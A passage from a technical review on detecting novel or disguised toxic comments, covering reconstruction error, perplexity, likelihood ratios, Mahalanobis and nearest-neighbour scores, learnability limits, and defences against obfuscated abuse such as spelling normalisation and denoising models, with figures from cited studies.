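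Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances between codes are reliable in general. An encoder maps many inputs to the same code, so an unfamiliar comment can have the same code as a familiar one. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that the reconstruction error should still be large for such a comment, because the decoder should turn its code into something familiar, which will differ from the input. This holds only if the code lies among the familiar codes and the decoder can copy all familiar inputs. The decoder may still perfectly copy an input whose code lies elsewhere. Zhou therefore recommends compressing as tightly as possible without losing the ability to copy familiar inputs, and checking the code separately.

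Zhou reconstructs the values that feed into a classifier's last layer instead of the image itself. These values are easier to compress tightly because they leave out many details that the classifier doesn't need. At first this made detection far worse, raising FPR95 from 42.0% to 99.5% with a standard set of 100 kinds of image as familiar data and crops of other photographs as unfamiliar data. Unfamiliar images tended to produce small values, which leave less room for error. Dividing the error by the length of the vector of values lowered FPR95 to 5.9%, and the complete method lowered it to 1.5%. The gain depended partly on the classifier, and FPR95 on the same image sets was 14.8% with a different network.

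The division by length is easy to try on comments, but the rest of the method may not transfer to a toxicity classifier. Zhou's encoder compresses each image to one number per class. With a toxic-or-harmless classifier, the decoder would have to rebuild several hundred values from only two numbers, so it might reconstruct familiar comments poorly too. The separate check of the code relies on the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so it inherits MSP's weaknesses for two classes. The classifier's values may also omit the new word that a detector should notice, because representing it did not help the classifier during training.

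*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) avoids compression by using a normalizing flow, a network that in theory can be run backwards without loss, so its reconstructions should be perfect. In practice, rounding errors grow where the network stretches space sharply, which tends to happen off the data manifold. Osada and colleagues increase this error by shifting codes that lie at an unusual distance from the centre. Their tests, like those of Denouden and colleagues and Zhou, use only images.

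Bouman and Heskes recommend that developers check any autoencoder before using it by generating codes, decoding them, running the results through the network again, and searching for low errors far from the familiar data. For an autoencoder that rebuilds comment vectors, this will find suspicious regions, but there may be no real comments in them. A more direct test is whether the autoencoder beats a simpler score. In Xiao and Fan's experiments, when each detector used its best vectors on each dataset, the nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 90.7% and the autoencoder had 89.5%. A developer who plans to add a distance to the reconstruction error should therefore also test the distance on its own.

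## Scoring unfamiliarity by density and distance

A developer who has only familiar comments can also score a new comment by density or distance. Density scores estimate the probability of the comment's text, usually with a language model trained on familiar comments. Distance scores measure how far the comment's vector is from those of the training comments. Both can detect a change of subject or platform well. There is little direct evidence on toxic comments, and none of the experiments below tests a detector on comments from a later period.

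### Perplexity

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the model's estimate of p(x), the probability of the whole text. Each extra token lowers the product, so long texts get lower probabilities than short ones, whatever they are about. Arora and colleagues tried the logarithm of p(x) as a score, with full-length film reviews as the familiar text and single sentences about films as the unfamiliar text. The AUROC was close to zero because the unfamiliar sentences were much shorter and so got higher probabilities.

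Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the T tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, however long the text is. A higher perplexity suggests a less familiar text.

Arora and colleagues print the formula for perplexity without its minus sign, so in this example it gives 1/10 instead of 10. This score is the inverse of perplexity and is higher for familiar text. Their results are sound because their rule flags a text when its score falls below a threshold. But a developer who copies the formula and flags high values will build a detector that flags familiar text instead of unfamiliar text, with an AUROC of 2% where theirs had 98%.

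Averaging doesn't completely remove the effect of length. As with reconstruction error, one rare token raises the average much more in a short comment than in a long one. Short comments therefore tend to have the most extreme perplexities, both high and low, and a single threshold will flag too many of them. A developer can reduce this by comparing each comment with familiar comments of similar length.

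### New subjects and new categories

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. For perplexity, they took the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on the familiar text. For MSP, they trained a similarly sized classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, on the labeled familiar text. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier on examples from both datasets in each pair to estimate how well a detector could do if it had seen the unfamiliar text.

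Twelve pairs mainly involved background shift. Six of these used reviews: sentences about films (SST-2), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and reviews of businesses (Yelp). The other six used SNLI, MNLI and RTE, three collections of sentence pairs for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The last two pairs involved semantic shift, with some categories of news stories or encyclopaedia entries as familiar text and the rest as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC in percent.

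| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Perplexity | MSP | Bag of words, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 100.0 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 100.0 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 99.8 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | 100.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 99.8 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 99.7 |
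| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 99.7 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | 97.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 99.7 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 |
| News, 5 categories | News, 36 other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| Encyclopaedia, 4 categories | Encyclopaedia, 10 other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |

Perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background shifts, and MSP did better on both semantic shifts. Arora and colleagues explain this by dividing features into semantic features φ_s and background features φ_b. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) is proportional to p(φ_s | y) p(φ_b | y) p(y). Background features have the same distribution for every label, so their term cancels, and an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't depend on them. The density p(x) = p(φ_s) p(φ_b) includes both terms, so it can reflect a change of subject. But a few new words that determine the label may have little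 effect on the density compared with ordinary variation in the rest of the text.

One experiment varied the amount of background shift by attaching between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to sentences about films. The text came from Wikipedia in the familiar set and from Civil Comments in the unfamiliar set. As the attached text got longer, perplexity separated the two sets better, while maximum softmax probability (MSP) improved less.

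In moderation, perplexity is likely to flag posts when a site opens a cookery forum, even if the classifier judges them all correctly. It may miss a new insult in familiar phrasing. "Turnip" at the end of a twenty-word complaint barely changes the average, and an insult made of common words might not change it at all. These results also do not show that MSP would catch the insult. The news classifier had five classes and the encyclopaedia classifier had four, so a text from a new category could fall between several of them, whereas a toxicity classifier usually has two.

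A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At the threshold needed to catch 95% of the Yelp reviews, the detector trained on IMDB also flagged 70.2% of familiar film reviews. For the news categories, the false alarm rate was 88.5%.

As with autoencoders, varied familiar text makes detection harder. Arora and colleagues also divided MNLI by source and compared five genres with each other, which gave 20 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar text. Perplexity beat MSP on all 20, with AUROCs between 60.6% and 92.7%. It did worst when the familiar text came from Slate, an online magazine that covers many subjects. Its AUROC for detecting government documents against Slate was only 61.3%, compared with 77.1% when the roles were reversed. Comments on a general news site are probably closer to Slate than to government documents in their variety.

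### Small edits and repetition

Arora and colleagues also tested both scores on eight challenge sets, which are collections of examples designed to expose a model's weaknesses. The familiar text was IMDB for the first set in the table and MNLI for the others. The figures are again AUROC in percent.

| Challenge set | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited just enough to reverse the opinion | 53.5 | 63.7 |
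| Template sentences that share many words but fail to follow from each other | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| "And false is not true" added | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| "And true is true" added once | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| "And true is true" added five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Random spelling error in one word | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning about numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 |

Perplexity was excellent on the template sentences but close to or worse than guessing on everything else. MSP never fell below 50%, but exceeded 65% only once. The edited film reviews are the most relevant to moderation. Crowd workers reversed each review's sentiment with as few changes as they could, much as changing one word turns "Only a poet would write that" into "Only a fool would write that". Perplexity scored 53.5% on these reviews, barely better than guessing.

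The very low perplexity values come from repetition. After a phrase has appeared once or twice, the language model gives the next repeat a high probability, which lowers the perplexity. Replacing a word with its opposite has the same effect, because the second sentence of the pair repeats nearly all of the first. A comment that repeats one insult thirty times can have a lower perplexity than an ordinary remark about the council, even though such comments are rare on the site.

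### Why a probable text can still be strange

Repetition is one case of a general problem with density. The single most probable outcome may almost never occur, because there are so many less probable ones.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 tosses. Typical sequences have around ten tails. Each is far less probable than 100 heads, but there are trillions of them. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept 100 heads as the most familiar result.

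The same thing happens with vectors. In a standard normal distribution with 100 dimensions, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2). A typical sample has r² close to 100, so the density at the centre is about e^50, or 5 × 10²¹, times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the region around it has a tiny volume compared with the shell further out. About 95% of samples lie between 8.6 and 11.4 units from the centre.

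In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. A detector that flagged low-likelihood inputs would therefore have missed the house numbers.

One remedy is to measure typicality, which means asking whether a text's average surprise is close to the usual value instead of whether it is low:

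t(x) = |log PPL(x) − H|

Here H is the average of log PPL over held-out familiar comments. In the coin example, typical sequences have a perplexity near 1.38 and 100 heads have 1.11, so the typicality score would flag the 100 heads. It would probably also have flagged some of the repetitive challenge examples. But it introduces a new kind of false alarm, because stock phrases such as "Well said, I agree" also have an unusually low perplexity. Typicality doesn't help with a small edit either, because an edited comment can have an average surprise close to H.

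### Rare words and likelihood ratios

Like reconstruction error, perplexity rises for harmless reasons, such as an unusual surname or a typing error. This may affect some groups of users more than others, since a model trained mostly on one variety of English will give lower probabilities to other dialects and to the phrasing of second-language writers. Arora and colleagues warn that someone could use such a detector to discriminate against groups whose writing differs in background features. They also suggest that it could help protect these groups. They cite a result on Civil Comments in which a standard classifier's accuracy was 34.2% lower on its worst identity group than on average, and suggest that a site could treat the classifier's verdicts differently where the background shift is large.

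Likelihood ratios are an attempt to cancel the effect of words that are rare everywhere. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the model of familiar data with a second, background model, which they train on deliberately corrupted inputs. For comments, the background model could instead be a general language model. If p is the site's model and p₀ the background model, the novelty score per token is

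r(x) = (1/T) [log p₀(x) − log p(x)] = log(PPL_site / PPL_background)

The second form requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. The invented perplexities below illustrate which problems the ratio can and can't fix.

| Comment | Site model | General model | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, this explains the council vote well." | 20 | 30 | −0.41 |
| The same comment with a very rare surname added | 60 | 90 | −0.41 |
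| "Fed the starter at 78% hydration, lovely open crumb." | 200 | 50 | 1.39 |
| "Log off, turnip." | 100 | 150 | −0.41 |

The surname triples both perplexities, so it doesn't change the ratio. The comment about bread gets a high score because its wording is common in general English but rare on this site. But the ratio also cancels the effect of "turnip", because the new use of the word was in neither model's training data. Plain perplexity would have ranked that comment second. A general model trained after the insult became popular would give the comment a higher probability and so raise its score, but the developer would then need a general model newer than the slang.

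### Mahalanobis distance

Distance scores use the vector that a neural network computes for a comment. The vectors of familiar comments vary much more in some directions than in others, so plain distance from the average training vector is a poor guide to novelty. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing the distance in each direction by the spread of the training vectors in that direction.

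A cloud of familiar points might be centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4, so (2, 0) is ordinary and (0, 2) is far outside the cloud.

For a classifier, the usual score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

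M(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the vectors spread along each dimension and how the dimensions correlate. A toxicity classifier has one average vector for toxic comments and one for harmless comments, and both classes share the same Σ. Squaring the two distances above gives 1 and 16, so their order stays the same.

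*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes a marginal version of the distance that uses a single centre for all the data, so it needs no labels. An operator who relies on a closed moderation service could compute it from last year's comments with any open language model.

Estimating the covariance matrix requires a lot of data. For vectors of 768 numbers, a common length, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if the developer uses fewer comments than dimensions. The method also treats each class as one oval cloud. Suppose half of the familiar comments lie near −10 on some axis and half near +10. A comment at 0 then has a marginal distance of zero, although no familiar comment is near it.

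A small distance doesn't prove that an input is familiar. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes an experiment that adjusted images to be as close as possible to the centre of a class. The results looked like random noise, yet the classifier assigned them to that class. Making them required access to the classifier and to the detector's averages and covariances, so such inputs may be rare. Typical high-dimensional samples also lie away from the centre.

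### The relative form and its problem with two classes

Some directions vary a great deal in all text and tell a detector little about novelty. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, try to cancel them by subtracting a second distance:

R(z) = M(z) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

μ₀ and Σ₀ are the average and covariance of all the training vectors, regardless of class. The score resembles a likelihood ratio, with the second term as the background model.

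With only two classes, the subtraction removes too much. Let d be the difference between the average toxic vector and the average harmless vector, and let π be the toxic share of the training data. The two covariance matrices are then related by

Σ₀ = Σ + π(1 − π) d dᵀ

Σ and Σ₀ differ only by a term in d, so R(z) depends on the comment only through w = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ₀), its position along the direction that best separates toxic comments from harmless ones. Two comments with the same w get the same relative distance, even if one is about the council and the other is about bread. The developer can avoid this by estimating μ₀ and Σ₀ from a large and varied collection of other text, but the results then depend on which collection is chosen.

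### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a comment's vector to the k-th closest training vector. It does not require the familiar region to have a particular shape, so it would be large for the comment at 0 in the example above. Because varied comments form many groups, there is reason to prefer this score to a method with one or two centres.

If k is 1, a single odd comment in the training data makes everything near it look familiar, but if k is 50, a legitimate subject with only thirty training comments always looks new. The detector must also store the training vectors and search them for each new comment. For the roughly two million texts in Civil Comments, vectors of 768 numbers take up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

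Nearest-neighbour scoring can fail when the reference data contains the kind of outliers it is meant to detect. Cao and colleagues left the outliers in the data when they ran their detectors, so a spam message's neighbours could include other spam. With three sets of vectors from OpenAI models, nearest-neighbour scoring had an AUROC of 17% to 32% on spam text messages, far worse than guessing. Another outlier method reached 88% with one of the same sets. The spam messages were probably so similar that each had close neighbours among the others. Many near-identical abusive comments could cause the same failure on a site that draws its reference set from unchecked recent comments.

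### Tests on toxic comments

The most direct test of these scores on toxicity data is in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They used a dataset of abusive and ordinary tweets and a dataset of Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition, treating each in turn as the familiar text and the other as the unfamiliar text. They computed the distance scores from RoBERTa both before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier on the familiar text.

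The table gives FPR95 as a percentage; random guessing gives 95%. The last column averages four tests of semantic shift, in which the unfamiliar texts came from new categories of news or new kinds of user request.

| Score | Tweets familiar, Wikipedia unfamiliar | Wikipedia familiar, tweets unfamiliar | New categories of news or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 96.3 | 56.9 |
| Energy | 89.7 | 96.3 | 54.2 |
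| Perplexity | 94.5 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis, released model | 44.4 | 73.7 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned model | 88.5 | 96.3 | 33.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, released model | 33.1 | 80.0 | 63.9 |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned model | 83.7 | 95.6 | 32.8 |
| Both Mahalanobis distances combined | 53.4 | 85.9 | 36.1 |

At this threshold, perplexity was no better than guessing on either toxicity pair, although it has detected background shift well elsewhere. Distances from the released model were clearly the best scores, but they still classed a third or more of the Wikipedia comments and at least 74% of the tweets as familiar.

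Their success may have little to do with language. The tweets averaged 17 tokens and the Wikipedia comments 68, so a score based only on length might also have done well. Chen and colleagues found direct signs that the released model's vectors contain information about length. While fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify film sentences, they repeatedly tested whether they could tell from a sentence's vector how long it was, or whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both became harder to tell as training went on, and the Mahalanobis distance became worse at detecting long film reviews. Fine-tuning discards features that don't help predict the labels, including some that help identify text from a different source.

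Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on new categories, roughly halving the FPR95 of both distance scores. Chen and colleagues did not test new kinds of abuse, and toxicity classifiers may not show the same improvement there. The semantic-shift classifiers in the study had between 4 and 150 classes, and training with that many labels forces a model to keep more distinctions between texts than the single one a toxic-or-harmless classifier needs.

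In the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues combine the two Mahalanobis distances by subtracting each distance's mean on familiar text, dividing by its standard deviation and averaging the results. The combined score had the lowest average FPR95 across all eight tests, at 36.5%, although it was worse than the released model alone on both toxicity pairs. It is a sensible choice when a developer doesn't know which kind of change to expect.

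The way texts were turned into vectors mattered as much as the formula. On the four background shifts, replacing RoBERTa with a larger version raised the released model's average FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance from 29.9% to 58.7%. Averaging the vectors of all tokens in the first and last layers, instead of using the single vector representing the whole text, raised it only to 36.0%. This averaging also lowered the FPR95 for new categories from 70.7% to 47.5%.

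Cao and colleagues got their best results on abusive posts with nearest neighbours, though even these were weak. Their test measured whether abuse stands out among ordinary posts, which is a slightly different question from whether new abuse differs from old abuse.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance separated harmful requests to a chatbot from ordinary requests for help. It beat the standard distance at every layer and model size tested. The familiar text was a single body of helpful requests, not split into toxic and harmless classes, so the two-class problem did not arise. But all the unfamiliar requests came from the harmfulness data, so the score may have detected harmful subjects in general. The paper also describes training a linear classifier on the frozen model's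 vectors, using a few known unfamiliar examples copied until both classes are the same size. Moderators who have found ten uses of a new insult could try this, but it would not help them detect the next one.

Recent surveys and benchmarks offer only indirect evidence about toxic comments. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) place distance-aware methods that need only one pass through a network in the top tier for OOD detection, and rate them as needing little computation. Their survey covers deep learning in general, so the rating is weak evidence about comments. Xiao and Fan found that a detector's results on a new text dataset can be predicted fairly well from results on earlier ones. A developer could therefore test a few combinations of vectors and detectors on the site's own comments and estimate the rest. Since none of Xiao and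 Fan's datasets consists of toxic comments, the site's own tests should count for more than the predictions.

### What a detector can guarantee

Each score in this section depends on a guess about where unfamiliar text will lie, and learnability theory studies when detection based on such a guess can be guaranteed to work. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) analyzes a detector that is trained only on samples of familiar data and must then label a mixture in which a share α is unfamiliar. The detector's risk is the proportion of labels it gets wrong. Detection is learnable if some method, given enough samples, almost certainly gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk in every situation the assumptions allow.

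Some errors are unavoidable if familiar and unfamiliar texts can be identical, as with the old and new uses of "What a turnip!". Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is not learnable even when the two kinds of data never overlap. For any method, some non-overlapping pair of distributions gives an expected risk of at least α(1 − α), where α is the proportion of unfamiliar texts. If α is 10%, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 10%. Detection fails in such cases because any finite sample fits many possible familiar regions, and the unfamiliar data could lie in whichever gaps the sample leaves.

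Further assumptions change the answer, as the next table shows. All of them include the absence of overlap.

| Additional assumption | Learnable? | Can the developer fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar data | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| A limit on how abruptly the familiar or the unfamiliar density can change | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
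| A convex familiar region, which contains every point between any two of its points | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| A convex familiar region and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The proof for a known gap uses a method much like nearest neighbours with k = 1. If the gap is wider than τ, the detector accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the familiar region. Filling that region can take an enormous amount of data in high dimensions. Splitting each of 100 dimensions in half produces about 10³⁰ cells, although real comments occupy only a small part of that space.

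Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Such a gap is plausible between comments and Python code, but doubtful between this year's comments and next year's, because most texts could have come from either year and a new insult may differ from an old compliment by one word. A developer can check for a gap by measuring nearest-neighbour distances for held-out familiar comments and for later comments that annotators have marked as new. If the two ranges overlap, no threshold on that distance will fully separate the two groups.

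## Detecting deliberately disguised abuse

Most language change happens for reasons unrelated to the classifier, as when people began writing about masks in 2020. But someone who disguises an insult can see which comments get through and change the next one accordingly. The disguised comments that reach readers are therefore unfamiliar in the ways the classifier handles badly.

Average error rates are misleading when a writer can keep trying new disguises. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of disguised insults and a writer tries five disguises of the same insult. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The same calculation applies to a novelty detector once writers notice it. Repeated attempts also undermine the most helpful assumption in Garov and Chaudhuri's theory, a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar text, because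 a writer can keep moving a comment towards ordinary language until it passes.

### What each kind of disguise does to a novelty score

| Kind of disguise | Harmless example | Scores that might notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "turn1p" | Perplexity and reconstruction error, mainly in short comments |
| Coded words | "unalive" for "kill" | Perplexity while the word is new, then only scores that use context |
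| Implication | "You would lose a debate to a doorstop." | None reliably |
| Machine rewriting | A fluent paraphrase of the doorstop remark | Typicality, if the text is unusually predictable |

Altered spelling is the easiest disguise to notice. A language model might treat "turnip" as one token but split "turn1p" into three that rarely occur together, which raises the perplexity. But an innocent typing error also raises perplexity, and in a long comment the other words dilute the effect. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured how well perplexity picked out texts in which a program had altered some letters. The AUROC was 71% on news items with a median of 44 words, but only 55% and 64% in two tests on film reviews with a median of 161 words. On Arora and colleagues' challenge set of random spelling errors, perplexity was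 worse than guessing.

Coded words are harder to detect. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes "algospeak", vocabulary that people use to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive". A new coinage stands out only until the site adds comments containing it to the training data. Many people also use algospeak to discuss sensitive subjects without abusing anyone, so its presence does not necessarily indicate abuse. Dog whistles, which carry a hidden message for one group, are often ordinary words and may never look new.

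*Cracking the Code* (2025) defines implicit hate as prejudice conveyed through sarcasm, insinuation or other indirect means. The doorstop remark consists of common words in a common order, so its density, distance and reconstruction scores are all ordinary.

Rewriting abuse with a language model can make it even harder to detect. Language models tend to generate probable words, so their prose often has lower perplexity than a person's, and a perplexity detector will rate it as more familiar. A typicality score might flag text that is too predictable, but it would also flag harmless comments drafted or translated with a chatbot.

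### Finding the weakness with functional tests

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which disguises work against a classifier. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from software engineering in which each test checks one ability. They chose 29 abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. The test set contains 3,728 short English texts, each checked by five annotators. Most of the texts were built from templates in which only the named group changes.

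Eighteen of the tests contain hate, and the other eleven contain harmless text that resembles it, such as text that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for a BERT classifier trained on tweets and for Perspective's "identity attack" score in December 2020.

| Test | Right verdict | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 98.6 |
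| Five kinds of altered spelling | Hateful | 43.9 to 69.9 | 68.2 to 88.7 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 85.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 39.5 | 28.4 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 15.6 |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 3.8 |

Perspective was 76.6% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied widely by type of text. It caught nearly all open hate but missed up to a third of the texts with altered spelling. It also wrongly flagged most of the texts that condemned or negated hate, which suggests that it relied heavily on particular words and phrases. A developer who looked only at the results for hateful texts might lower the threshold to catch more disguised abuse, and so flag even more people who were objecting to abuse.

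Accuracy on the harmless texts alone is just as misleading. SiftNinja, another commercial classifier, classified 86.6% of them correctly but caught only 9.0% of the hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one weakness, and that a fixed set of texts can't test for language change.

All five of HateCheck's spelling tests contain hate, so a novelty detector that flagged every misspelled comment would pass them all. To measure false alarms, developers also need harmless comments with the same alterations. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) provides matched neutral and toxic Korean texts in both plain and disguised forms. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends HateCheck's functional tests to ten languages, with the spelling tests adapted for Arabic and Mandarin because tricks that depend on the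 Latin alphabet have no direct equivalent in those languages.

### Undoing the spelling before classification

The cheapest defence is to normalise the spelling, so that the classifier receives words it knows. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Replace characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters, but only inside words that are otherwise Latin.
2. Replace digits and symbols with letters where this turns an unknown word into a known one, as with "turn1p".
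3. Join single letters that someone has separated with spaces.
4. Run the classifier on both the original and the normalised comment, and compare the two results.

The operator can compare the classifier's scores before and after normalisation. If the estimated probability of toxicity jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the original spelling was hiding something the classifier can recognise. That is stronger evidence of disguise than high perplexity, which rises for any odd spelling. But the comparison works only when the classifier already recognises the hidden word as toxic. If its training data never included "turnip" as an insult, correcting "turn1p" does not help it detect the abuse.

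Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added spelling normalisation to a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters. This raised macro F1 on deliberately altered text by 6.9 percentage points, and the alterations changed two-thirds fewer verdicts. The classifier's training had already included typing errors, look-alike characters and digits in place of letters, so normalisation seems to help even when a model has seen such text before. These figures cover only the alterations in the test, and a writer who learns the normalisation rules can look for a change they don't cover.

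Each rule can also damage ordinary text. Replacing digits turns "4x4" or "B2B" into nonsense if the rule doesn't check for known words first. Replacing every Cyrillic letter would ruin a comment written in Russian. In Polish, "sad" is an orchard and "sąd" is a court, and people often omit the accents when typing on a phone, so a program that restores them has to guess. Replacing every unknown word with the nearest known one is the riskiest rule because it may turn a surname or a dialect word into an insult. If the operator uses the higher of the two toxicity scores, normalisation can add false alarms but never remove any. The operator should therefore test it on harmless comments from dialect speakers and second-language writers before it goes live.

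### Training a network to repair disguised words

A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct original sentences from damaged ones, so it learns to repair words without hand-written rules. The developer passes its internal vectors to a toxicity classifier, hoping that a damaged word and its original produce similar vectors. The autoencoders described earlier instead score a comment's novelty by how badly they copy it.

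Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, built a network that recovers disguised words from their spelling and the words around them. Context is necessary because some disguises are real words. "Duck" is sometimes a misspelled swear word, but not in a sentence about a duck swimming. During training, the researchers altered 70% of the words and hid 10%, and the network had to predict the originals.

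They tested it on Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition. A program altered the spelling of words associated with toxicity, added harmless words taken from the same comment, or did both. Ten people rated the toxicity of a sample of 200 comments, and the changes made no statistically significant difference to their ratings. The table gives recall on toxic comments, in percent. The combined model averages the other two models' probabilities.

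| Test comments | BERT | Denoising model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.4 | 89.4 | |
| Altered spelling | 60.8 | 64.2 | |
| Added harmless words | 88.2 | 81.0 | |
| Both changes | 60.4 | 59.7 | 72.5 |
| Both changes, after training the classifiers on similar ones | 76.5 | 73.3 | 79.9 |

The denoising model was slightly better than BERT on altered spelling but worse when the program added harmless words, and the two were about equal when it did both. Most of the improvement came from training on altered comments, which raised BERT's recall from 60.4% to 76.5%.

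That training lowered BERT's F1 on unaltered comments from 0.685 to 0.653. Together with the reported recall, this implies that precision fell from about 55% to 51% and that BERT wrongly flagged about 15% more harmless comments. Before the extra training, the combined model also had lower precision than BERT alone, about 50% compared with 59%, with a recall of 72.5%. The results after the extra training are better evidence for combining the models, because the combined model then had higher recall than BERT at about the same precision.

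Kurita and colleagues did not test writers who knew about the defence. The same program altered both the training and test text, which favours any model trained on its alterations. They note that the method requires knowing the kinds of spelling change in advance, though not which words the writer will change. They give no separate false-alarm rates for dialect or ordinary misspellings.

### Measuring density inside the classifier

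Some disguises replace whole words instead of letters. Researchers usually produce them with a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier's label changes. The resulting text can be grammatical and contain no unknown words.

Yoo and colleagues look for these texts in the classifier's own vectors. Such a program normally stops as soon as the verdict changes, which tends to leave the text's vector near the boundary between the classes and outside the region where training examples are common. The detector works as follows:

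1. Take the vector z that feeds into the classifier's last layer, for a sample of training texts.
2. Compress the vectors from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA, a form of principal component analysis that can follow curved patterns.
3. For each class, find the slightly more than half of the texts whose vectors are most tightly grouped, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ from those alone. This stops a few odd training texts from distorting the estimates.
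4. Score a new text by its distance from the class c that the classifier predicts, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + log det Σ_c, where z is now the compressed vector.

The first part of the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the second accounts for how widely the class is spread. The score ranks texts by how improbable they are under a normal distribution fitted to the class.

The next table shows how many altered texts each method caught when the threshold wrongly flagged 10% of normal texts. TextFooler, a widely used attack program, altered the texts, and BERT was the classifier. The simple density score omits steps 2 and 3. The word-frequency method looks for rare words and, unlike the others, needed altered texts for tuning.

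| Score | Film reviews (median 161 words) | News items (44 words) | Film sentences (16 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48.7 | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| Word frequency | 84.6 | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Simple density | 86.3 | 77.8 | 33.3 |
| Full method | 96.6 | 95.8 | 66.1 |

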